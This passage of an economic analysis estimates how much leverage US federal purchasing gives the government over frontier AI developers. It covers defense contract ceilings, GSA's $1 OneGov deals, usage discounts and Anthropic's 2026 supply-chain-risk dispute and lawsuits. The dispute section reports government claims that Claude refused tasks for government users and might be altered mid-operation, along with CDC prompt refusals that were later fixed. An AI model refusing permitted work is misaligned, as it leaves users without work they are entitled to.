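The share had fallen far below its 2025 level by the time of the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* reported in March 2026 that Anthropic was on track for almost $20 billion in annual revenue.

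| Developer | Date | Yearly revenue used | $100 million as a share | Time to earn $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July–September 2025 | $5.5 billion, annualized from the quarter | 1.8% | 6.6 days |
| Anthropic | March 2026 | Almost $20 billion, annual rate | 0.5% | 1.8 days |
| Anthropic | October 31, 2026 | About $81 billion, run rate | 0.12% | 11 hours |
| OpenAI | June 2025 | $10 billion, recurring revenue claimed by the company | 1.0% | 3.7 days |
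| OpenAI | Early 2026 | $25 billion, rumored run rate | 0.4% | 1.5 days |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | $50 billion, press estimate of run rate | 0.2% | 18 hours |

Anthropic's share fell by a factor of about 15 in little more than a year, and OpenAI's fell by a factor of five. Breaking Defense put OpenAI's share at 2% in June 2025, twice the figure in the table, because it compared the whole ceiling with one year's revenue. That comparison was fair because the agreement was then due to end within about a year.

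When the government broke with Anthropic in February, Fortune (2026) wrote that losing a $200 million contract was "not a huge blow" to a company expecting at least $18 billion in revenue that year. The contract's $200 million ceiling is 1.1% of $18 billion, and the $2 million obligated is about 0.01%.

The $100 million's share of Google Cloud's revenue fell by only about half in the year after the award, because Google Cloud's revenue grew more slowly than Anthropic's. It is an even smaller share of Alphabet's total revenue, most of which has nothing to do with AI contracts.

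The award may have mattered most to xAI, the youngest of the four. If its revenue was $1 billion a year at the time, an award used up to its ceiling would have equaled 10% of that. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so the government could threaten a much larger loss than xAI's award if it were willing to put SpaceX's rocket contracts at risk in a dispute over AI. Mathews reports that Elon Musk's companies have won more than $38 billion in government contracts over the years, and that President Trump threatened to cancel them during a public quarrel with Musk in June 2025.

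### What the defense AI budget buys

The awards look like a small start next to the defense AI budget. Dubach's figure of $13.4 billion for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) was the department's request for autonomy, mostly for drones. Breaking Defense (2025) gives $9.4 billion for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground vehicles. That left $1.2 billion for supporting technology such as autonomy software. MeriTalk reports another $200 million specifically for AI and automation.

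The comparison with a $1.8 billion AI budget the year before is also doubtful. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) says fiscal 2026 was the first year with a dedicated budget line for AI and autonomy. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the money spread across hundreds of programs. The total therefore depends heavily on what officials count as autonomy, and some of the apparent growth may come from a new definition.

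Frontier developers could compete for some of the supporting software. But even if all $1.4 billion for software and AI had gone to them, the four would have had to split it. If the department had reached all four ceilings at an even pace, it would have spent $400 million a year, or 3% of the request. The $8 million it obligated at signing was 0.06% of the request.

The fiscal 2027 request is much larger. MeriTalk reports $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, the systems that connect commanders with forces across the services, including $46 billion for a multiyear effort to build a "sovereign AI arsenal". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* describes a $4.2 billion procurement request for sovereign AI infrastructure, a program that had no funding in the previous two years. Much of the infrastructure money is likely to go to companies that make chips, build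 data centers or run cloud services, so Google and SpaceX could benefit more than a developer that mainly sells access to its models.

The request includes a separate $75 billion for drones and defenses against them. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that $54.6 billion of it would go to the Defense Autonomous Working Group, a small office that had $225.9 million the year before. Only $1 billion of the working group's money is in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). All of the $4.2 billion for infrastructure depends on reconciliation, a special procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority. Congress may not grant these requests, so a developer estimating G should discount the headline figures.

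Contract data are a better guide to what agencies actually buy. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. Their potential value was $91.8 billion, 98.9% of it from the Defense Department. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion, or about 8% of the potential value. The obligated share of the four developers' awards was even lower at signing, and the combined $8 million is equivalent to 0.11% of the $7.2 billion.

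The companies with the most valuable contracts are Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. These firms mostly supply analysis, engineering or finished systems. Some of them pay frontier developers for models, but the contract totals do not show how much. Searching contract descriptions for "AI" is also a crude method, since it can include a large contract in which AI plays a minor part and miss one whose description never uses the term.

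Even so, the total puts an upper limit on the size of the market. Obligations of $7.2 billion over 31 months are about $2.8 billion a year. If all of that had gone to Anthropic, it would have equaled about 3.4% of the company's October 2026 run rate.

### Later defense agreements

The department has since made broader agreements with some of the same companies. In late February 2026, as its relationship with Anthropic broke down, it reached a new deal with OpenAI. It also agreed with xAI to bring Grok onto classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.

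On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection AI. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reports that the companies' products would be available through GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI portal. More than 1.3 million defense personnel had adopted the portal by then. In fall 2025, Anthropic had begun talks about joining the portal, and those talks led to the dispute over how the military could use Claude.

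| Agreement | Date | Published value | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO prototypes, four developers | June and July 2025 | $200 million each | Contract ceiling |
| CDAO prototypes, four developers | June and July 2025 | $1,999,998 each | Obligation at signing |
| Cyber Command training, OpenAI | October 2025 | $3.5 million | Obligation |

The amounts under the 2026 agreements are harder to estimate, but the number of GenAI.mil users allows a rough calculation. If the department paid $20 a month for each of 1.3 million users, it would spend $312 million a year. That would equal 0.6% of OpenAI's estimated run rate if OpenAI received all of it, but several suppliers would share the money. The price could also be far lower, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered their products to federal agencies for $1 or less in 2025.

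Developers may value these agreements for more than the contract revenue. OpenAI has also agreed to sell to government customers through Amazon's cloud. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Teams With AWS to Strengthen Government Partnerships* cites a report that companies see high-profile government work as a sign that a supplier is trustworthy. According to the report, government contracts may not be worth much by themselves, but they can help OpenAI win larger corporate clients. Losing a small defense agreement could therefore reduce a developer's commercial sales, and those lost sales belong in the spillover loss S.

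### How much spending would make a larger share

Defense spending on AI is growing quickly, so it might eventually give the department more leverage. The test is how much a developer would have to earn from federal buyers for them to supply 5% or 10% of its revenue. If other customers bring in C and the target share is s, the federal revenue needed is

F = s × C ÷ (1 − s)

For a 5% share, federal buyers must spend about $53 million for every $1 billion that other customers spend. For a 10% share they must spend about $111 million. Treating all current revenue as coming from other customers gives these amounts:

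| Developer | Revenue from other customers | For a 5% share | For a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $81 billion | $4.3 billion a year | $9.0 billion a year |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | $2.6 billion a year | $5.6 billion a year |

To get 5% of its revenue from the government, Anthropic would need 43 times the yearly value of its full defense contract ceiling, and OpenAI would need 26 times. Neither company would have reached 5% even by winning all $1.4 billion of the fiscal 2026 request for software and AI. Bringing both companies to 5% would take $6.9 billion a year, more than half of the $13.4 billion autonomy request, which includes drones.

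The fiscal 2027 request could lead to a larger share of revenue, but only if much of the money reaches model developers. Suppose Congress granted the full $58.5 billion for AI and command and control, and the department spent a tenth of it in one year, split equally among the four developers. Each would receive about $1.5 billion, equal to 1.8% of Anthropic's revenue and 2.8% of OpenAI's.

Those shares would also shrink if commercial sales kept growing. Suppose Anthropic had $100 million a year in defense sales now, and its other revenue grew 50% a year, far more slowly than in 2026. Defense sales would take about 13 years to reach a 5% share if they doubled every year, and between five and six years if they tripled. At the tripling rate, the department would by then be paying Anthropic about $38 billion a year, nearly three times the department's whole fiscal 2026 autonomy request. A slump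 in commercial AI sales would raise the federal share much faster.

The department could also concentrate its spending on one company. OpenAI would need only 4.5% of the $58.5 billion to reach a 5% federal share. But if the department spent billions of dollars a year on one developer's models, it would probably have built many of its systems around them and would find it hard to switch to another developer. In the inequality, F would be larger, but p, the chance that the government carries out its threat, would probably be smaller.

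Growing defense budgets could give the department more leverage over smaller developers. A company with $900 million a year from other customers would reach a 10% federal share with $100 million a year in defense sales, the yearly value of one 2025 award at its ceiling. Reflection AI, for example, raised $2 billion in 2025 and now has a defense agreement, as do much larger companies. A young developer might accept conditions that Anthropic or OpenAI would refuse, but the government would then have the most influence over companies that have not yet built the most capable models.

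## The GSA discount deals and civilian spending

While the Defense Department was signing agreements with high ceilings, civilian agencies were getting frontier models for almost nothing. In August and September 2025, GSA made OneGov deals with all four developers at $1 or less. OpenAI and Anthropic began charging agencies for actual usage in fall 2026, so civilian sales may soon be large enough that a threat to withhold them would matter to the developers.

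### The first deals

GSA announced OpenAI's deal first, in August 2025. It let any federal agency have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. Anthropic matched the price that month, and GSA opened the Claude deal to Congress and the courts as well as executive agencies. Google offered a price of $0.47 on August 21, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). In September, xAI offered a lower price of $0.42, for what GSA called the longest term of any OneGov AI agreement.

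| Product | Price per agency | Length | What the developer included |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI) | $1 | One year | 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models; training |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 | Up to one year | Enterprise and government versions; technical support |
| Gemini for Government (Google) | $0.47 | One year | AI platform and tools; 20% off Google's own cloud services |
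| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 | 18 months | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast; engineers to help agencies set them up |

Sources differ on the Claude price. GSA announced $1 per agency, but its discount catalog, *OneGov IT*, listed $1 per user in August 2026. Carahsoft, the reseller that handled the deal, priced it per organization and limited the offer to Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models, excluding the more capable Opus.

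The amounts are tiny either way. In May 2026, a GSA official said agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people (FedScoop, *OneGov AI deals are ending*). At $1 per order, that would have brought in about $120 in total. At $1 per user, it would have been $3.4 million, which Anthropic now earns in about 22 minutes.

The developers also had to pay for computing, so they almost certainly lost money on every active user. An agency that canceled a $1 deal would have saved the developer money in the short run, so mF in the inequality was negative.

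### Why a developer sells at a loss

Developers expected to charge more later. Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research, in Briefly's *AI bigwigs bow to US gov't demands on pricing*, presumes they will embed their services in agencies' operations and then raise their rates. The terms of the deals fit that explanation. According to Carahsoft's page for Gemini, agencies had to renew at a per-user price when the promotion ended. xAI's deal offered a route to paid subscriptions with more features and higher usage limits. Free training and engineering help also got employees used to one company's product, which makes a later sale easier.

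Competition also pushed prices down. Once OpenAI had offered ChatGPT for $1, a rival that charged normal prices risked having millions of federal employees learn a competitor's product instead. Axios (2025) added that other industries might follow the government's lead.

There is some evidence that the strategy works. Anthropic said in October 2026 that use of Claude across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year, though usage was probably very low at the start. Google has turned one OneGov discount into a larger sale. Executives at Google and Carahsoft told FedScoop that savings from a OneGov deal enabled the Transportation Department's contract for Google Workspace, the company's email and office software. About 50,000 employees were still due to move to it. The Workspace sale is an imperfect guide to what will happen with Gemini, because Workspace was discounted by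 about 70% while Gemini was nearly free.

During the $1 period, nearly all of the government's purchasing leverage came from G, the value of future federal sales, and S, the spillover loss. A developer had a financial reason to accept agencies' conditions if it expected the agencies to become good customers, but not if it expected them to keep paying $1.

Ask Sage, a company that sells agencies access to several developers' models, challenged the $1 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, arguing that the deals got around federal purchasing rules and misled agencies about the real cost. GAO, which hears disputes over federal contracts, dismissed the protests in December 2025 without ruling on the prices. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) explains that GSA had only modified an existing contract and that GAO does not review how agencies administer contracts. The contract belonged to Carahsoft, according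 to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025).

### The move to usage pricing

OpenAI's new agreement took effect on October 1, 2026, and runs for 27 months. Agencies pay half the list price for tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. GSA says agencies pay no platform fee and have no minimum order. State, local and tribal governments can also use the deal.

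Will (2026) reports in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that OpenAI is also waiving its $15 monthly license fee per user. More than 1 million government employees already had access to ChatGPT. If each of them would otherwise have paid for a license, OpenAI is giving up $180 million a year, or about 0.4% of its estimated October run rate. The new deal extends access to about 23 million people.

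Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that Anthropic kept its original price for an extra month, until October 31. On October 27, Anthropic announced a 40% discount on usage, again with no minimum. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), the discount covers direct purchases now and will cover purchases through cloud providers in the coming months.

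Google and xAI still offer their promotional prices. Google has extended the Gemini deal twice, first to November 15, 2026 and then to February 28, 2027, according to Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. GSA's price list, GSA's *Buy SI* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the agency's new term for AI), showed these offers on November 25, 2026:

| Developer | Price | Available until | Eligible governments |
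|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% off usage | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal |
| Anthropic | 40% off usage | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal |

A large buyer often asks for most-favored pricing, a promise that no other customer pays less. It may also require the seller to report sales and usage, so the buyer knows how much business it could take away. GSA mentions neither term in announcing the OpenAI deal, nor does Anthropic in its own announcement. GSA says only that the OpenAI agreement includes its standard AI terms, which are meant to help safeguard government data.

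In December 2025, Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop that he expected developers to bring figures on each agency's usage and the cost of serving it to renewal talks. GSA's price list gives discounts and end dates but no usage figures.

Agencies also got generous terms in that Anthropic gave them 40% off without asking for the minimum payments it seeks from large companies. An agency can therefore stop buying without paying a penalty, which makes a threat to leave more believable and raises p. It also means Anthropic can't count on the revenue.

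### What Anthropic's discount implies

Anthropic says the discounts should save the government an estimated $1 billion. That figure can be turned into an estimate of what governments will pay. If a discount d saves an amount A, then the usage is worth A ÷ d at list price, and customers pay the remainder:

List value = $1 billion ÷ 0.4 = $2.5 billion

Amount paid = $2.5 billion − $1 billion = $1.5 billion

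The agreement lasts about 26 months, from late October 2026 to January 2029:

$1.5 billion × 12 ÷ 26 ≈ $0.69 billion a year

This is about 0.85% of Anthropic's October 2026 run rate of $81 billion and nearly seven times the yearly value of the company's defense agreement at its ceiling.

The estimate assumes that the $1 billion covers the entire agreement. If it were a yearly figure, governments would pay $1.5 billion a year, or 1.9% of the run rate. The estimate also assumes that the savings are measured against list prices and, most importantly, that Anthropic has forecast demand correctly. A seller announcing a discount has an incentive to forecast high demand.

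The $0.69 billion includes state, local, tribal and territorial governments, so it overstates the federal share. Anthropic says about 500 US government organizations use Claude, but it does not say how much of their spending is federal. The table shows how much the answer depends on that proportion.

| Federal proportion of the purchases | Federal payments per year | Share of $81 billion run rate |
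|---|---|---|
| 25% | $173 million | 0.21% |
| 50% | $346 million | 0.43% |
| 75% | $519 million | 0.64% |
| 100% | $692 million | 0.85% |

Even $692 million a year may be hard to reach, because the 500 organizations would have to spend an average of almost $1.4 million each. Only about 1,900 of Anthropic's customers had brought in $1 million or more in the year to September 2026, so the average government user would have to be among the company's largest accounts. Some federal departments could spend far more than the average, but many of the 500 are probably small state or local offices.

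Spending is also likely to start low and rise. If it doubled each year, governments would pay about $410 million in the first twelve months, or 0.5% of the October run rate. Anthropic's other revenue will probably grow during the agreement too. If Anthropic's run rate doubled to $162 billion, $692 million a year would be 0.43% of it.

The direct loss is smaller than the payments because Anthropic would no longer have to serve the usage. Anthropic spends about 15 cents on serving customers per dollar of revenue. If its average customer pays close to list price, serving the same usage at a 40% discount costs 25 cents per dollar of revenue, so m is about 75%. If half of the purchases are federal, losing those $346 million of sales would reduce yearly profit by about $260 million.

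A loss of $260 million is enough to matter if the government's condition is mild. At an $81 billion run rate and an 85% margin, the two-week delay in the earlier worked example would cost Anthropic about $265 million, nearly the same as a year of lost federal sales. Losing the defense agreement alone would directly cost it at most $85 million a year, far less than the delay. But Anthropic would lose the full $260 million only if almost every civilian agency stopped buying, and agencies have not yet spent the money.

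OpenAI has not published a comparable savings estimate. Government customers would supply 1% of its estimated $50 billion run rate if 1 million users paid an average of $500 a year for usage worth $1,000 at list price. Someone who occasionally asks ChatGPT for a summary would use much less than that, while a programmer running coding agents could use much more.

### What GSA counts as savings

GSA says OneGov had saved about $1.68 billion by September 2026, including $1.4 billion from AI agreements that gave about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. The AI savings come to $400 per employee, or about $33 a month for a year. The $1.4 billion looks like the list price of a software license for every employee with access, whether or not they used it.

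If GSA did calculate it that way, agencies would never have spent most of the $1.4 billion, because few would have bought a $400 license for every employee, including those who rarely used the product. The figure is better read as the list value of what developers gave away to win customers. It is almost useless for estimating developers' revenue from the government, since for the $1 deals a larger saving means only that the developer gave away more.

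Anthropic's $1 billion estimate could have a similar weakness. If it depends on how many people are eligible to use Claude, and many of them never do, the $1.5 billion in payments will not be made.

### Civilian spending in federal records

Contract records suggest that civilian agencies had spent little on AI before the new deals. Denford and colleagues counted federal contracts that mention AI and found that only 1.1% of their potential value came from outside the Defense Department, or about $1 billion over 31 months ($390 million a year). If civilian agencies had obligated 8% of that potential value, the average for all the contracts, they would have committed about $31 million a year. Much of that would have gone to consultants and software companies that do not train frontier models.

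The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has been one of the most visible civilian buyers. It gave all its staff ChatGPT in fall 2025 and added Claude in December, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. On October 19, 2026, HHS gave notice that it intended to buy Claude from Anthropic without competition so that employees could keep using it. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports the plan but gives no price.

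As a rough illustration, if 60,000 HHS employees each used $50 of tokens a month at list price, the department would pay $21.6 million a year after a 40% discount, or 0.03% of Anthropic's October run rate. Usage could be many times higher if HHS used Claude to process claims or run large research projects.

HHS obligated $561.8 million to companies classed as software publishers in the twelve months to October 2026, $81.9 million more than in the previous twelve, according to Sweetspot's *Top HHS software publishers contractors (NAICS 511210)* (2026). If the whole increase had gone to Anthropic, it would have equalled 0.1% of the company's run rate. HHS can also buy AI under other industry codes, so these figures are only a rough guide to its AI budget.

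Based on these figures, civilian federal agencies probably spend between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars a year on frontier models. The lower end fits the contract data through March 2026 better, and the upper end allows for growth in usage since then and the switch to usage-based pricing.

A few hundred million dollars a year would make a developer a fairly important federal software supplier. GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* sorts suppliers into tiers by annual federal spending, with $200 million to $500 million in the second tier and more than $500 million in the first. If federal agencies paid Anthropic $346 million a year, it would fall in the second tier, but that sum is less than half a percent of its run rate. To account for 5% of Anthropic's revenue, the government would have to spend $4.3 billion a year. It could afford that, since it buys more than $100 billion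 of information technology a year, but it would have to redirect about 4% of its technology spending to one company.

### Why the totals are uncertain

Federal records often name the reseller instead of the company that made the product. Agencies bought both ChatGPT and Claude for $1 through a contract held by Carahsoft, a reseller. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security put software from more than 70 vendors under a single $2.7 billion agreement with Carahsoft, according to FedScoop's *DHS consolidates software purchasing under $2.7B Carahsoft contract* (2026). A search of contract records for "Anthropic" or "OpenAI" could miss orders placed through such an agreement.

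Cloud purchases are even harder to trace. Agencies that build their own tools can use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, where the charge may appear on the same bill as storage and computing. Anthropic counts the full price of those sales as revenue, but a federal record may list only a payment to Amazon.

AI also comes bundled with other software. Microsoft's OneGov offer included a free first year of Copilot, its AI assistant, for some customers, alongside discounts on office software and cloud services. Google includes Gemini in some editions of Workspace. Perplexity, an AI search company, charges agencies $0.25 for a product that runs several developers' models. When the free periods end, part of an ordinary software subscription may pay for a frontier model, and the agency may never see a separate price for it.

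These problems mostly cause undercounting, but double counting is also possible. GSA runs USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several models for a fee plus the cost of usage. Adding an agency's payment to GSA and GSA's payment to the developer would count the same money twice.

GSA describes its use of resellers for the early OneGov deals as transitional and plans to move more agreements to direct contracts with software makers. Direct contracts would make it easier to see how much each developer earns from federal agencies, although revenue from cloud and bundled purchases would still be hard to trace.

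### Agencies' dependence on the sellers

Low prices may have weakened the government's position more than the new revenue will strengthen it. Tillipman argued in a March 2026 paper on OneGov that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". Federal purchasing rules warn agencies about sellers who enter below cost and raise prices later. She thinks the main obstacle to switching is that employees build projects and habits around a tool and do not want to start again. If an agency took the tool away, employees might also use AI without permission. A Thomson Reuters survey found that 27% of government professionals already used AI tools that their organization had not approved.

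The HHS award is the best evidence for her view. The department said only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summarizing and data analysis. ChatGPT and Gemini can do all of these, and Gemini was still available for $0.47. Tillipman told FedScoop the notice looked like an admission of dependence. HHS seems willing to pay for usage mainly to avoid moving its employees to another product, though it may also think Claude does the work better.

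But HHS had already cut off Claude once, in March 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department told employees they could no longer log in as of that day. An employee of the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, said the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*. The FDA began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini. After a court blocked the order, GSA restored Anthropic's products to its purchasing schedule on April 3, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

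The administration carried out the threat even though agencies' dependence on the product made doing so disruptive. So reliance on a product does not reduce p to zero. It may reduce p a lot in routine disputes over price or contract terms, where an agency's managers weigh the disruption themselves, but much less when the president gives the order.

The renewals are also evidence against complete lock-in. If agencies could not leave, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had little reason to give them 50% and 40% off until the end of 2028, and Google would not have extended its $0.47 offer twice. Agencies still face a sharp increase from $1. Their bills may also be hard to predict, because a few heavy users can account for much of the cost under usage pricing, as an analyst at the research firm Forrester warned in FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*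 (2026). GSA advises agencies to set usage limits, which would control costs and also limit the revenue a developer could lose.

Centralized buying should help the government bargain. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies lose leverage when they buy separately. GSA can negotiate for all of them and can remove a supplier from its schedule in one step. But individual agencies decide what to order, and some current and former officials told FedScoop that OneGov leaves it unclear who should enforce a supplier's contract. If GSA negotiated a safety condition, someone would have to check compliance, and agencies would have to be prepared to stop buying from a supplier that violated it.

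After its award to Anthropic, HHS plans to hold a competition for frontier models and sign agreements with several developers. If employees regularly used models from more than one developer, the department could drop a supplier with much less disruption than it faced in March. But each developer would also have a smaller share of the department's spending to lose.

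## Anthropic's loss of defense business in 2026

President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products, which led HHS to cut off Claude, followed a dispute over how the military could use them. The dispute is the closest thing to a direct test of the government's leverage as a buyer over a frontier developer. The government demanded that Anthropic loosen its limits on military use, threatened to stop buying, and carried out the threat when Anthropic refused. Because the government wanted looser limits, the case tests how strong a buyer's threat can be but is only indirect evidence about whether a threat could make a developer more careful.

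### The demand and the refusal

Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude were already in place when the Defense Department bought it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the history in her August 2026 ruling. The usage policy for defense customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the department asked Claude to do. While they were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

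In fall 2025, during the talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was exchanging draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

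Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite", said that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic did not accept by then, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats undercut each other, because threatening to force Anthropic to keep selling Claude made the threat to stop buying it less believable.

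Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it, such as the Defense Department. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it supported all lawful national security uses apart from its two exceptions.

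Hegseth's announcement threatened much more than a defense contract, because Amazon and Google, which resell Claude and supply much of Anthropic's computing power, also sell to the military. Taken literally, the announcement would have forced both companies to choose between Anthropic and the Defense Department.

The formal designation, which reached Anthropic on March 4, was much narrower. It excluded the company from supplying products for national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. The same morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had signed off on a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat.

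### The government's case

The Department of War argued that it could not build military systems around a model that might refuse to work. The D.C. Circuit accepted that argument by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, concluded that the department could not be sure Claude would perform as needed. He relied on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, on more than one instance in which those restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and on a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation.

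Michael's memo went further, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation, and that the model could degrade as Anthropic updated it. At a hearing on July 30, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

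The government could not sustain some of its claims in the litigation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. Cloud providers and the department also test each new version before approving it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgments into a future version. It conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on its distrust of the company.

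In Lin's account, there was also little evidence of refusals. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the overseas operation began when an Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software vendor, questioned Claude's use. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

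A military buyer can still reasonably prefer a supplier that doesn't have its own list of forbidden uses. Lin agreed that the department could choose another supplier. She objected to the punishment that went beyond that choice: the order to other agencies, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the designation.

### The lawsuits

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Section 3252, a military purchasing law, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers similar risks from "any person", and challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

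| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court | Temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation | Civilian agencies and contractors could resume buying |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to pause the designation under the 2018 act | The Defense Department could keep excluding Claude |
| August 27 | District court | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims | Anthropic became entitled to a permanent injunction |
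| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 act | Exclusion from defense work remained in force |

The D.C. Circuit refused a pause in April after weighing "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military buys AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government appealed Lin's March injunction but did not ask for an emergency stay. The appeals court in California put that case on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

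The courts ruled differently partly because the two laws differ, but they also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that the government wanted to punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The D.C. Circuit found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

The government's motive for punishing a developer affects how much leverage it gets from a threat. If officials punish developers for refusing a term, a developer can avoid punishment by accepting the term. If they are punishing criticism, a developer might do better to refuse quietly, or it might accept the term and be punished anyway. Lin interpreted one government filing as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties just by accepting the department's terms on February 27.

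The earlier inequality assumed that a developer escapes the penalty by complying. If it still faces the same penalty with probability q after complying, it should accept only when

K < (p − q) × (mF + S + G)

If the probability of harm is 0.9 when a company refuses (p) and 0.3 when it complies (q), the threat has two-thirds of the force it would have if compliance guaranteed safety. If q is as high as p, the government has no leverage, however much damage it can do. Anthropic probably expected q to be low on February 26, because Hegseth had presented acceptance as the way to avoid the threatened harm.

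On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

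For now, the two sets of rulings have removed much of the threatened loss of business outside defense, but left most of the direct loss from defense work. The Defense Department may exclude Claude, but other agencies may buy it, and companies with military contracts may use it in their other work. According to Wiley Connect, the Justice Department had already conceded in the California case that the Section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other federal or commercial work.

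Contractors may still be nervous. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

### What Anthropic expected to lose

In March, Anthropic's chief financial officer Krishna Rao, head of public sector Thiyagu Ramasamy, and chief commercial officer Paul Smith gave the courts sworn estimates of the company's losses. The table divides the figures reported by The Standard into direct and spillover losses.

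| What was at risk | Amount | Type of figure | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected defense contracts | More than $150 million | Annual recurring revenue | Mostly direct |
| All work for the Defense Department | Hundreds of millions of dollars | 2026 revenue | Direct and spillover |
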